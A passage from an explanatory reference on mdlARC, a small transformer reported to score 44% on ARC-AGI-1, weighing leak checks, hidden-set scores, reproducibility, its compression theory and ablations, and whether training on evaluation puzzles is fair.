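The newer program has a second safeguard besides the filter. It trains only on example pairs, so a duplicate that got past the filter would add only pairs that the model trains on anyway. This safeguard would fail if a test pair from the original puzzle had become an example pair in the ARC-AGI-2 file, because the model would then train on the answer.

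The score rules out a large leak of test answers into the training data, because a network trained on the answers to most of the 400 puzzles would solve far more than 44% of them. A small leak would be too small to detect from the score. Ten leaked answers would add about 1.4 points, since the model would have solved four or five of those puzzles anyway. Anyone with the code could check for leaks by searching the training data for the 400 test outputs, including rotated and recoloured copies.

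### Scores on hidden puzzles

Testing on puzzles the developer has never had is the best protection against both tuning and leaks. On ARC-AGI-1, though, a lower score on hidden puzzles is normal even without tuning or leaks. In its testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public puzzles as easier than the semi-private ones, and it accepts a new result if the two scores are within 10 points of each other. For ARC-AGI-2, where the sets are better matched, the limit is 3 points.

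Older systems also scored higher on public puzzles than on the semi-private set. In ARC Prize's table of 2024 results, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 scored 8% on the public set and 4.5% on the semi-private set. Greenblatt's system reached 50% on public puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 43% on the semi-private set, although the two runs may have used different settings.

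For mdlARC, a semi-private score between 34% and 44% would count as good agreement. This check is loose because the semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so a score of around 40% could be off by about 10 points by chance alone. The check would detect severe overfitting, but not a gain of three or four points from tuning.

In December Mithil predicted that the model would do better on the private puzzles than on the public ones, which would be unprecedented for ARC-AGI-1. The post's main chart showed the model's public score alongside other systems' private scores, which Mithil called "shady" and "a risky bet". The reasoning in the README, *27.5% on ARC-AGI in just $2 using a 28M transformer*, was that the private puzzles differ from the training puzzles, and that training on the private puzzles' grids would make them familiar to the model. The 44% version gave up half of that advantage,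 because it no longer learns to predict input grids. Mithil's posts don't include a score on the private puzzles that would test the prediction.

Answering readers in September 2026, Mithil claimed that the model scores about as well as TRM on the private set of hidden puzzles. Mithil also claimed to be tenth in the world on that set on Kaggle, the website that hosts the ARC Prize competition, and to have once been fourth. Mithil declined to say more while the competition was running.

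**The Kaggle ranking comes from a different benchmark, so it isn't evidence for the 44%.** According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the contest used the ARC-AGI-1 format from 2020 to 2024 and switched to ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The 2026 competition also had a track for the interactive ARC-AGI-3, but Mithil told the same readers that the model would not do well there without significant changes. So the ranking must refer to ARC-AGI-2, on which the 67-cent model scores 7%.

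It probably refers to a different model as well. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, and winners have to publish their code, so anyone could have entered a copy of that solution in 2026. An entry at 7% is therefore unlikely to have placed tenth. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combined the 2025 winner with their own program and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. Mithil also mentioned having reached much higher performance than the published model. The contest allows 12 hours on four Nvidia L4 cards, so the entry could have used a far longer run than 90 minutes on one RTX 5090.

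It is less clear which benchmark Mithil's comparison with TRM refers to. If he meant ARC-AGI-1, the comparison would support the 44%, because it would mean that mdlARC does about as well as TRM on puzzles neither developer had seen. If the comparison came from the 2026 competition, it would mean a score of about 7% or 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Mithil gave no score, and ARC Prize has not confirmed one.

ARC Prize released the final results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. It is unclear where Mithil finished.

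At least one of the top entries was a very different kind of system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that ran a compressed version of a 176-billion-parameter language model on the four L4 cards and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. A high ranking for Mithil against such entries would be impressive, but it would measure whatever system Mithil entered. The 67-cent model would still need its own test on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

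To have a system tested on the semi-private set, researchers first submit it to ARC Prize's community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported. ARC Prize then selects a few exceptional open-source entries to test. The program must start with one click from a Kaggle notebook, finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. mdlARC would easily meet the time and cost limits, and it already has a mode for private puzzles.

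In late November 2026 the community leaderboard had no entry for mdlARC, so the 44% remains Mithil's own measurement. The leaderboard did include HRM, TRM and a TRM variant called ARM, whose developer reports 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $3. mdlARC's absence doesn't count against the result, because ARC Prize tests only a small number of systems and developers have to submit their own work.

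### Who has rerun the code

Mithil has made the experiment cheap and easy to repeat. Following the December README, users upload one notebook to a cloud service, choose an A100 and press "run all".

There is little evidence that other people have reproduced Mithil's results, and what exists concerns the December version. The programmer Yacine Mahdid interviewed Mithil on video about the 27.5% result. An automatic summary of the interview, Video Highlight's *For 2$ This Method Solve ARC-AGI v1 at 27.5%?*, mentions only a couple of people who had reproduced the result with Mithil's code, and adds that real reproducibility needs independent verification. The summary garbles many names and terms, so it is a weak source. At least one other programmer has copied the December code to a separate GitHub page, but that doesn't show that anyone ran it. It is unclear whether anyone other than Mithil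 has repeated the 44% run.

A rerun would answer only some of the doubts. It could confirm that the program produces about 44% for about the stated price, and a few reruns would show how much the score varies, which Mithil did not report. But reruns would repeat any mistake in the code. If a test output had leaked into the training data, for example, every rerun's score would be inflated too. The effects of tuning would also remain, because the reruns would use the same settings and the same 400 puzzles.

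A reimplementation is a stricter test, in which someone writes a new program from the description (three coordinates per token, one embedding per puzzle, eight layers and so on) and checks whether it reaches a similar score. An accidental leak in Mithil's data loading would be unlikely to reappear in a program written separately. If the new version scored only 30%, that would mean either the description omits something important or the original contains an error.

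*arc tiny transformer models* is the nearest thing to independent support, though it isn't a reimplementation. It uses its own set of 19 tokens and training code. It also adapts to the evaluation puzzles before answering, and takes a vote over 128 altered versions. Its 47.75% makes Mithil's figure more believable, because another small transformer reached the same range on these puzzles. It doesn't confirm that mdlARC's design can do so, or establish how either network would score on unpublished puzzles.

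## The compression theory and the experiments that tested it

Mithil had a theory about ARC solvers before building one. It is based on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which gave mdlARC the "mdl" in its name. The theory explains why the December version trained on input grids as well as outputs. Mithil's later experiments support one part of the theory and are evidence against another.

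### Learning as compression

According to the MDL principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data. For a model *M* and data *D*, the length to minimise, in bits, is

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains the two terms with a sender and a receiver. Alice and Bob both have the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the correct labels. She sends a model, followed by whatever Bob still needs to recover the labels from the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct label probability *p*, that label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A more elaborate model takes more bits to send, but it predicts better, so the labels take fewer. Memorising the labels saves no bits, because a model that contains every label is as long as the list of labels.

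The term *L*(*D* | *M*) is the training loss summed over the whole dataset and expressed in different units, so a network that predicts data better also compresses it better. Mithil therefore treats compressing data and training a network to predict it as the same thing.

### Three kinds of uncompressed data

In *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, Mithil starts from a deliberately naive solver that looks for the shortest program *P* that turns every example input in a puzzle into its output. A description of the puzzle can then include *P* instead of the outputs, but it still has to list the inputs cell by cell. A 30 by 30 grid takes 900 × log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3,000 bits. Three example pairs of that size take about 18,000 bits, and *P* can save at most half of that.

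Mithil identified three kinds of data that such a solver leaves uncompressed:

- **Example inputs.** The inputs of a puzzle usually have a lot in common, such as the same kinds of objects on the same background. A program that generates both grids of each pair could exploit this.
- **Other puzzles.** Many puzzles use the same concepts, such as symmetry or one object hiding another, so a solver should not learn each puzzle from nothing. This applies to hidden puzzles too, which a solver gets only when it takes the test. Mithil concluded that test-time training is "100% necessary".
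- **Test inputs.** These share patterns with the examples but sometimes differ from them in a systematic way. In one of Mithil's illustrations the test grid is rotated by 90 degrees.

The argument about test inputs is the weakest. Compression helps with prediction only if the training and test data come from the same source, and a rotated test grid breaks that condition. Mithil's solution was to train on the test input as well. Mithil wrote that solvers that don't do this should all score zero, then gave three reasons why they don't: some puzzles have no such shift, others have a shift that also occurs elsewhere in the training data, and augmentation or a specialised design can cover the rest. With so many exceptions, the claim is hard to test. The argument is also incomplete, because predicting a rotated input teaches a network what rotated grids look like but not what the rule does to them.

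### The joint-description argument

Write *K*(*X*) for the length of the shortest program that outputs *X*, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and *K*(*Y* | *X*) for the shortest program that outputs *Y* when it is given *X*. Two results connect them:

*K*(*X*, *Y*) = *K*(*X*) + *K*(*Y* | *X*) + a small term

*K*(*Y* | *X*) ≤ *K*(*Y*) + a small term

Together they give

*K*(*X*, *Y*) ≤ *K*(*X*) + *K*(*Y*) + a small term

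Describing two datasets together therefore takes no more bits than describing them separately, apart from a term that grows only with the logarithm of the total length. The saving is *K*(*Y*) − *K*(*Y* | *X*), the information the two share. The blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* explains this reasoning in a summary of a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Mithil watched a talk by Sutskever on the same subject while looking for a justification for training on inputs.

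The miniature puzzle from the start of this reference shows where the savings come from. Each of its six example grids has four cells, and each cell takes log<sub>2</sub> 10 = 3.3 bits to encode. There are only 36 possible inputs (four corners, nine colours), so log<sub>2</sub> 36 = 5.2 bits are enough to specify one.

| How to describe the three example pairs | Bits for the grids |
|---|---|
| List every cell of all six grids | 80 |
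| List the inputs and compute the outputs from the rule | 40 |
| Give one position and colour per input and compute the rest | 16 |

The table leaves out the space needed to write down the rule and the pattern of the inputs. In a puzzle this small, including it would probably cancel the saving.

On larger grids, the savings easily exceed it. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), by Sébastien Ferré, gives bit counts for one ARC puzzle, counting each example ten times. The starting description takes 12,377 bits, with 10,654 for the inputs and 1,723 for the outputs. The solution reduces the total to 1,839 bits. A solver that explained only the outputs would still need about 10,700. So Mithil is right that a solver can find most of the possible compression in the inputs.

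However, Mithil exaggerated the saving in a footnote to the November post, estimating that *n* pairs take about log *n* bits under joint compression. That would be true only if a short program could produce each grid from its number alone. In the miniature puzzle, somebody chose a corner and a colour for each example, and recording that choice adds 5.2 bits for every new pair.

Mithil also overlooked that Ferré had been compressing inputs and outputs together since 2021. The November post names CompressARC, a network trained on one puzzle at a time, as the only solver that does this. *MADIL* (Ferré, 2025) describes the mature version of Ferré's method, which searches for short descriptions of both grids in terms of hand-written patterns, such as a background colour, a symmetry or a grid of smaller grids. This version scored 7% in the 2024 ARC Prize competition.

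### From an ideal compressor to a trained network

A solver doesn't have to describe the inputs at all, because the puzzle supplies them. Applied to the inputs *I* and outputs *O* of a puzzle, the first equation above reads

*K*(*I*, *O*) = *K*(*I*) + *K*(*O* | *I*) + a small term

Only *K*(*O* | *I*) matters for answering. An ideal compressor that minimised this term would already have the inputs and could use every pattern in them without adding to the description length. MDL therefore allows the inputs to be left uncompressed, and in Shaw and colleagues' version Bob has them from the start.

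The case for training on inputs depends instead on a limitation of real networks. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* points out that a neural network can't take an entire dataset as its input, so it can't look up patterns there as needed. Training it to predict all the data is a practical way to get those patterns into its weights. This may well work, but the theorem doesn't show that it does, so experiments have to test it.

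Training also finds a working network rather than the shortest possible one. No algorithm can compute *K* for arbitrary data, and gradient descent makes small improvements from a random start. Shaw and colleagues measured how much difference this can make. They proved that a transformer with enough layers and memory can in principle compress any dataset about as well as the best program. They then designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions and tested it on a simple task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

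| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the generalisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | short description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The test used strings of lengths outside the training range, and guessing gets about half of them right. The transformer could represent a short solution that scored better on the objective by a factor of more than 3,000, but gradient descent from random weights didn't find it.

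Mithil's training loss covers only *L*(*D* | *M*), not the length of the model. The 800 public puzzles have about 2,600 example pairs, which take at most 16 million bits to list cell by cell. The December version of the network had 28 million weights, so even at one bit per weight it would be longer than the data. Networks often compress to far below their raw size, as Shaw and colleagues note, and weight decay favors simpler networks. But Mithil hasn't published a compressed size for mdlARC, so it is unknown whether the network is a good compressor in the full MDL sense.

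### The predictions and the ablations

The November post ends with three predictions:

- Every solver will improve once it compresses the data it currently ignores.
- After that, developers can remove hand-made tricks such as augmentation without losing performance.
- Some solvers will do better without the tricks.

Mithil later ran ablations on the 44% model, changing one thing at a time. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives these results:

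| Version | Score | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 44% | 176 |
| Training on inputs as well as outputs | about 40% | 160 |
| Ordinary 1D positions instead of 3D | 24% | 96 |
| No puzzle embedding | 24% | 96 |
| Training on each puzzle separately | 20% | 80 |

Mithil reports one figure for each version, with no repeated runs or error bars, but the three large drops are far too big to be chance. The 95% margin on the gap between 44% and 24% is about 6 points, even if one treats the two scores as coming from different sets of puzzles.

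### Training on the inputs

In December Mithil credited the model's low cost and much of its performance to training on inputs, and suspected that vanilla transformers had failed on ARC because nobody had trained them this way. After a debate on Twitter, Mithil added a note to *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* calling the claim "too confident" and naming the 3D positions as another possible explanation. The post's answer to why the model worked is "idk".

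The 44% version no longer trains on inputs. Mithil reports that both the training loss and the test loss got worse, yet the score rose and varied less between runs. Mithil changed a dozen other things at the same time, so the ablation is better evidence of the effect of training on inputs. In the newer design, training on inputs gives about 40% instead of 44%, which Mithil calls about the same. If single runs scatter by about 1.2 points, as estimated earlier, a 4-point difference is more than chance would usually produce, but one approximate figure isn't enough to be sure that training on inputs slightly lowers the score. The ablation shows no sign of the improvement that the theory predicted.

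This contradicts the prediction that *every* solver would improve, at least for example inputs. It is unclear whether the ablation also trained on test inputs, as the December version did, so the claim about test inputs remains untested. In November, there was already some evidence against training on inputs. In the post's table of existing solvers, Mithil notes that it made one system with test-time training perform worse, though with many confounding factors.

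A worse loss can go with a better score because the loss measures confidence, while the score depends only on which token is most likely. If a network gives the correct colour a probability of 0.6 in each of 100 cells, its average loss is 0.51, but it gets the grid right because the correct colour is the most likely one in every cell. Another network gives the correct colour 0.999 in 99 cells and 0.01 in the last. Its average loss is only 0.05, so it compresses the grid about ten times better than the first network, but it gets the last cell wrong and so fails the puzzle. However, Mithil doesn't say whether the old and new losses cover the same tokens, and if they don't, they aren't comparable.

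A problem Ferré had encountered with MADIL may explain why training on inputs doesn't help. In some puzzles the outputs are much smaller than the inputs, and MADIL's search focused entirely on compressing the inputs. Ferré fixed this by giving the two equal weight. In the puzzle with the published bit counts, the solution explains the outputs completely, and 97% of the remaining description is about the inputs. A network trained on both grids has the same problem. Late in training, much of its remaining error is in arbitrary details of the inputs, such as which corner is coloured, and trying to predict those details doesn't help it predict the outputs.

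MADIL can reject descriptions of a puzzle that don't fit the test input. Ferré considers this legitimate but unnecessary for most ARC puzzles.

### Training on all the puzzles together

The idea that a model should share what it learns across puzzles has held up much better. mdlARC scores 20% when it trains on each puzzle separately and 44% when it trains on all of them together. Even the 20% score means that a network starting from random weights can solve about 80 puzzles from a few example pairs each, plus altered copies of those pairs.

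The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of sharing. Mithil doesn't say how long each separate run lasted, or whether the learning rate and other settings, chosen for a thousand puzzles, were adjusted for one. But *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of similar size with a different network, VARC, which treats each grid as an image. VARC scores 54.5% on the same 400 evaluation puzzles when it first trains on the 400 training puzzles, expanded with generated examples, and then adapts to each evaluation puzzle. Without the first stage, it scores 26.4%.

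Hu and colleagues also found that VARC's score fell by about 10 points when they adapted it to all the evaluation puzzles together instead of one at a time. The compression theory doesn't predict this drop. If more shared data always meant better compression and better compression meant better answers, the score should have risen. The team suspects that long training on the evaluation puzzles made the network forget what it had learned from the training puzzles. mdlARC may avoid this because it mixes both sets throughout a single run. Training mdlARC on all the training puzzles plus one evaluation puzzle at a time would test this, but Mithil hasn't published that experiment.

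There is also good evidence that test-time training matters, though "100% necessary" is too strong. When N8Programs ran its 50-million-parameter network from *arc tiny transformer models* without test-time training and took a single answer, the network solved 9% of the evaluation puzzles. Adding test-time training and voting raised this to 47.75%.

### Augmentation

By Mithil's theory, a perfect compressor with access to all the data would not need augmentation, which could only harm it by contradicting correct information. A model that does need augmentation is either a weak compressor or has ignored some of the data. The December version trained on all three kinds of data and still used augmentation. So does the 44% version, both in training and for its vote. Mithil writes that a surprising amount of performance remains without augmentation, but doesn't give a score. **The prediction that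 augmentation would become unnecessary is therefore still unconfirmed.**

Results from VARC suggest that Mithil's prediction will be hard to fulfil. Hu and colleagues measured a gain of 2.9 points from moving the grid around on a larger background, and another 6.2 points from enlarging it by random factors. With voting over 510 views, VARC solved 49.8% of puzzles with its first answer, up from 35.9%. VARC doesn't learn to predict inputs, so this isn't a strict test of the prediction, but it shows how much a small network can gain from such tricks.

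Mithil was right that augmentation can hurt. The November post describes a puzzle in which recoloured copies could teach a model the wrong fill colour. The 44% version avoids one form of this problem by leaving colours that appear only in outputs unchanged. That fits the prediction that some solvers would do better without their tricks, but Mithil didn't measure the effect of this change separately.

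### Removing the positions or the puzzle embedding

Mithil concludes from the ablations that good representations (the 3D positions and the puzzle embedding) contribute most to the score. Each adds 20 points in this design. The compression theory did not centre on them, although Mithil argued in December that a shared embedding shortens the description of a puzzle.

The puzzle embedding ablation shows that mdlARC needs some information about the rule, but not that a learned vector is a better way to provide it than the example pairs. mdlARC doesn't receive those pairs when it answers, so without the embedding it has only the test input to indicate which rule applies. Any solver would do badly under those conditions. Surprisingly, mdlARC still solves 96 puzzles. It presumably recognises many of them because it trained on example inputs with the same colours and layout, and then applies the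 rule stored in its weights.

The position result also has two possible readings, because going from three dimensions to one removes both the rows and columns and the layer coordinate that lines up the input with the output. Mithil argued that three dimensions would beat two, but there is no two-dimensional ablation to test this.

Mithil didn't publish a result with both parts removed, so it is also unclear how they interact. If their contributions simply added up, the score without them would be about 4%. If both are necessary for the same 80 puzzles, it would be about 24%.

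The ablated models might also catch up with more training. Mithil raised this possibility in the draft *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, but cut it from the finished post, where a chart caption says both ablations "saturate at 25%". A flat curve at the end of a run is weak evidence of a ceiling, because the learning rate falls towards zero there and every model stops improving. A run several times as long, with the learning rate schedule stretched to match, would be a better test. Even if the ablated models caught up, their slower learning would count against them in a project about learning quickly from little data.

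### Position encoding in other networks

Other researchers have also found that ordinary transformers struggle with ARC grids unless they get help with positions. In *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each of the 400 public training puzzles, using a million generated examples of that puzzle, and tested it on new examples of the same kind. This was a much easier task than the one Mithil gave his network, because each network had to learn only one rule and had plenty of data.

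A plain vision transformer, the standard transformer for images, solved 18% of the test grids and often got the size of the output wrong. Li and colleagues then padded every grid to a fixed size, marked its borders with special tokens, and encoded each cell's row and column. This raised the score to 66%. They reached 75% by adding the distance between cells, a learned balance between a cell's position and its colour, and a number for the object that each cell belongs to. The distances helped most. The team used ready-made image software to find the objects, which is the kind of hand-made help that Mithil wants to avoid.

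These scores depend heavily on the amount of training. On ten puzzles, Li and colleagues' best network solved less than 1% of the test grids after 500,000 examples per puzzle and 73% after a million. Because the jump is so sudden, a plain transformer that fails after a million examples might succeed after two million. The team also used a single random seed and ran its ablations on 100 of the 400 puzzles.

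Costa, Freire and Oliveira (2025), in *The Role of Positional Encodings in the ARC Benchmark*, showed how one-dimensional positions can hurt performance on grid puzzles. They trained one copy of a language model on a puzzle about connecting cells of the same colour with horizontal lines, and another copy on the same puzzle rotated by 90 degrees. The copy trained on the horizontal version did much better. The model's position encoding favours nearby tokens, and flattening the grid puts the cells of a column far apart.

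Costa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on ten puzzles, one at a time. Two-dimensional position encodings beat the original one-dimensional encoding at every model size. They also beat rotary encodings with 10,000 examples per puzzle, but rotary encodings were slightly ahead with 100,000. A good position encoding seems to matter most when data is scarce, as it is for mdlARC.

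In VARC, by contrast, replacing two-dimensional rotary positions with one-dimensional ones lowers the score by only 3.5 points, from 54.5% to 51.0%. The difference is probably real, since four runs of the full model had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but it is far smaller than mdlARC's 20-point drop. The likely reason is that VARC places every grid on a background of fixed size, 32 patches wide. The patch directly below is therefore always 32 places further along, and the network can apparently do without two-dimensional positions. In mdlARC's sequences, such distances vary from grid to grid.

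The 47.75% network may be an exception to this. N8Programs published it in the standard format of Qwen3, an open language model that normally uses one-dimensional rotary positions. If the network also uses them, it matches mdlARC's score without 3D coordinates. It also trained on 3 billion tokens before adapting to the evaluation puzzles, which would fit Costa and colleagues' finding that one-dimensional positions do well with enough data.

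## Whether training on the evaluation puzzles is legitimate

The 44% model trains on example pairs from the same 400 puzzles it is scored on. This looks suspicious to many people, and an argument about it began on Twitter in December 2025. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, there were experienced researchers on both sides. The argument resumed on Hacker News in September 2026.

People were often arguing about different things. Some thought the model had trained on the answers. Others objected that it learned from test inputs or from all the puzzles at once. Still others thought a system built only for ARC defeats the purpose of the benchmark. These objections need separate replies, because someone can accept that the model did not train on the answers and still think learning from 400 puzzles at once is unfair.

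### Whether the model trained on the answers

The worry is reasonable because the file for each public puzzle contains the answers. Its "train" part has the example pairs, and its "test" part has the test inputs with their correct outputs. The December program built its dataset from both parts. If it had kept the test outputs of the evaluation puzzles, the network could have memorised them and the score would be worthless.

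Mithil states that he hid these outputs, and in September he told readers they could delete them before training. Deleting them would be a good check, because a program that doesn't train on the answers should do equally well without them. The newer program is easier to trust on this point because it builds its training data from the "train" part alone. As explained earlier, a score of only 44% also rules out a large leak.

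Training on the evaluation puzzles' example pairs differs from training on their test pairs, because every solver receives the example pairs as part of the question. ARC Prize considered the same issue when it analysed HRM, which trained on 960 puzzles: 400 from the training set, 160 from ConceptARC and all 400 from the evaluation set. It concluded that this "does not imply any data leakage", because HRM had not trained on the evaluation puzzles' test pairs.

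ARC Prize then ran HRM on the semi-private puzzles, training it on their example pairs. It scored 32%, compared with 41% on the public set. If HRM had overfitted the public puzzles, ARC Prize would have expected a score of perhaps 10% or less. Nobody has published such a test of mdlARC, but HRM's result is good evidence that this way of training can work on puzzles whose answers are secret.

### Learning from test inputs

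Researchers usually keep test inputs out of training, even when the answers are withheld. Suppose developers are building a network to detect a disease in a hospital's X-rays. They set some X-rays aside to test how well the network will do on future patients. If the network trains on those images, it may adapt to their peculiarities, such as the settings of one machine, and the test score will then overestimate its accuracy on future patients.

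Twitter users made this criticism in a note they attached to Mithil's December announcement. A Hacker News reader quoted the note as calling the approach fundamentally flawed because training on the inputs leaks information.

Mithil replied that this was **transductive learning**, an accepted method since the 1990s. In ordinary, inductive learning, a learner works out a general rule from labelled cases and then applies it to later cases. A transductive learner has the unlabelled test cases from the start and only needs to label those. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who introduced the idea, argued that if you only need answers for particular cases, you shouldn't first solve the harder problem of finding a rule for all possible cases.

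Unlabelled cases can help a learner classify new ones. Suppose a blood test gave 2 for a healthy person and 8 for someone who was ill. With no other information, the best guess for the dividing line is halfway between them, at 5, so a reading of 5.5 counts as ill. Now suppose the people still to be diagnosed have readings of 1, 3, 4, 5.5, 6, 8.5 and 9. Together with the two known cases, these readings form two groups with a gap between 6 and 8. The dividing line is therefore more likely to be around 7, which changes the answer for 5.5 from ill to healthy without any new diagnoses.

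This is fair when the test cases are the only ones that matter and every competing method has the same access to them. A library sorting a fixed archive, for instance, has no reason to ignore the unsorted documents. It isn't fair when the score is supposed to predict performance on later cases, as in the hospital example.

An ARC puzzle is more like the archive, because the solver always receives the test input before it has to answer, and the input doesn't contain the answer. In the miniature puzzle, training on the test input 0 0 / 0 8 can teach a network that colour 8 exists and that the coloured cell can be in the bottom right corner, but not that the grid should be filled with 8s. Mithil also thinks that ignoring test inputs makes little sense if the goal is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while people use it.

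ARC Prize has rewarded a system that learns from test inputs. According to *Why all ARC-AGI solvers fail today (and how to fix them)*, CompressARC compresses the test input along with the example pairs. It won the $5,000 third paper prize in 2025 (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

This objection applies to the December version but not to the 44% version, which doesn't train on test inputs. Many of the September comments missed this change. One long defence of the model on Hacker News explained how it benefits from learning to predict the test questions, though the model no longer trains on them. In the draft *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, Mithil wrote that the change "completely negates" the criticism, which is true for the 44% result. He still considers training on test inputs legitimate.

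The word "transductive" adds to the confusion because ARC researchers use it in another sense. Chollet and colleagues apply it to any model that predicts the output grid directly instead of first writing a program that produces it, as does *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, the paper that won first prize in 2024. In this sense mdlARC is transductive whatever it trains on, and a prize for "transduction" doesn't show that the organisers approve of training on test inputs. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Mithil used the word for models that take in all of a puzzle's grids at once, and later added a note that this was wrong.

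### Learning from 400 puzzles at once

When ARC Prize tests a language model, the model solves each puzzle separately and carries nothing over to the next. mdlARC trains on the example pairs of all 400 evaluation puzzles before it answers any of them, so what it learns from one puzzle can help with another. The evaluation puzzles are also harder than the training puzzles. A solver trained only on the training set would have to generalise from easier puzzles to harder ones, whereas mdlARC trains on examples from the harder ones.

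The model's score on a puzzle therefore depends partly on which other puzzles come with it. That is awkward for a benchmark meant to measure how well a solver works out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The 44% version is also still transductive in a broader sense. If a whole puzzle counts as one test case and its hidden output as the label, the model has access to all the test cases during training.

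Mithil calls this objection "valid, but again nuanced", and he responded by training the model on each puzzle separately, which gave 20%. But this experiment also removed the training puzzles, which nobody objects to using. Adding one evaluation puzzle at a time to the training set, as proposed earlier, would be a fairer test.

ARC Prize's experiments with HRM give a very rough idea of what that test might show. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the 400 evaluation puzzles alone, its score fell from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize guessed that training on each evaluation puzzle separately would give about 21%, which is close to what Mithil later measured for mdlARC. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's gain over separate training comes from the other evaluation puzzles. If the same is true of mdlARC, it would score about 32% when trained on the training puzzles and one evaluation puzzle at a time.

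The real figure could easily be higher, because the model may learn many of the same concepts from the training puzzles as from the other evaluation puzzles. VARC, the vision-based network, even did better when it adapted to one puzzle at a time.

Mithil's best defence is that the official competition gives every entrant the same opportunity. Each entrant's program gets all the hidden puzzles and 12 hours to solve them offline, then submits its answers together. Mithil says entrants are then told only their total score, not which puzzles they solved.

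The lack of feedback matters because a program that was told after each puzzle whether its answer was right could add the correct answers to its training data and improve on the remaining puzzles. Mithil agreed with readers that this would be training on the test. A team could still learn a little from its total scores by entering repeatedly, and the 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition submitted an average of about ten entries each. ARC Prize limits this by using the semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and the private ones for the final ranking.

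mdlARC fits these conditions unusually well, because it can do all of its training inside the competition. Mithil estimates that the 90-minute run would take slightly longer on the competition's four L4 cards than on his RTX 5090. Repeating the whole run for each of 120 hidden puzzles would be impractical, since it would take 180 hours even at the original speed. A developer who wanted to treat the puzzles separately would have to train on the public puzzles beforehand and then adapt briefly to each hidden one. *How to Train Your HRM*, a paper on training HRM with limited computing power, separates these stages: training in advance, fine-tuning on the evaluation puzzles, and specialising in a single puzzle.

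Joint training is fair between competition entrants, but it makes comparisons with language models unfair. In its testing policy, ARC Prize aims to use the same procedure for every test-taker, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers". mdlARC gets context that a language model in the official test doesn't. Mithil has partly accepted this. He removed language models from his main chart and now compares mdlARC with HRM, TRM and CompressARC.

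The comparison with people is less clear. The two people who tested the original private set attempted all 100 puzzles, so they could apply what they learned from earlier puzzles to later ones. But they presumably did not study the examples of all 100 before answering the first.

### The exam analogies

Both sides compared the model to a student. One critic on Hacker News described university students who practised for exams on copies of old ones, which sometimes contained the same questions as the new exam. The students had no answer sheets, but the critic said that in mathematics most of the benefit came from working through the questions.

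Mithil, who posts there as evilmathkid, agreed that this would be cheating, because those students spent more time on the questions than the exam allowed. He first compared his approach to bringing a textbook to the exam and learning the subject there. He later compared it instead to a student who is born during the exam, receives a training set and the questions, and learns everything before time runs out.

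The second comparison is accurate for the network's weights, which start out random and get all their training in 90 minutes, but not for the design. Mithil had the same 400 puzzles for months and could change the model after seeing its scores, which makes him rather like the student with the old exam papers. Hidden puzzles would be new to both him and the network.

A reader, TZubiri, objected that bringing a textbook to an exam is normally cheating too. Mithil answered that it isn't in an open-book exam. Another reader said he always read nearly the whole exam before starting, partly because some questions helped with others, and Mithil said he had often done the same. These comparisons can't settle the matter, because whether a student may bring a book or read ahead depends on the exam's rules.

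### What ARC Prize's rule covers

Critics most often quote ARC Prize's rule that "the test taker must not know what the test will be". They take the test taker to be the AI system. On that reading, mdlARC breaks the rule because it trains on the evaluation puzzles before answering them.

Mithil considers the system's designer to be the test taker. He thinks the rule is meant to stop developers from studying the evaluation puzzles and building what they find into the model, not to restrict what the model learns during the test.

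The sentence comes from the "Dataset Security" section of the testing policy. The next sentence is about keeping the evaluation data private. The rest describes the public and hidden sets, ARC Prize's agreements with AI companies that they won't keep the puzzles, and its checks for leaks. The section doesn't mention test-time training.

Mithil's definition of the test taker is probably wrong, because elsewhere in the same policy ARC Prize writes of "test-takers (whether AI or human)", which clearly means whoever solves the puzzles. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that definition. The rule is about advance knowledge of the test, and a network that starts with random weights when the test begins has none. A language model already trained on the hidden puzzles would be a much clearer violation.

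The rule also makes little sense for the public evaluation set, which anyone can download. ARC Prize offers the public puzzles for research and development, and lets people publish their scores on them if they state which data they used, how they tested, and that the results are unverified. Mithil and his critics can agree that the policy is unclear, since he also thinks ARC Prize should improve the wording.

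### How ARC Prize has treated test-time training

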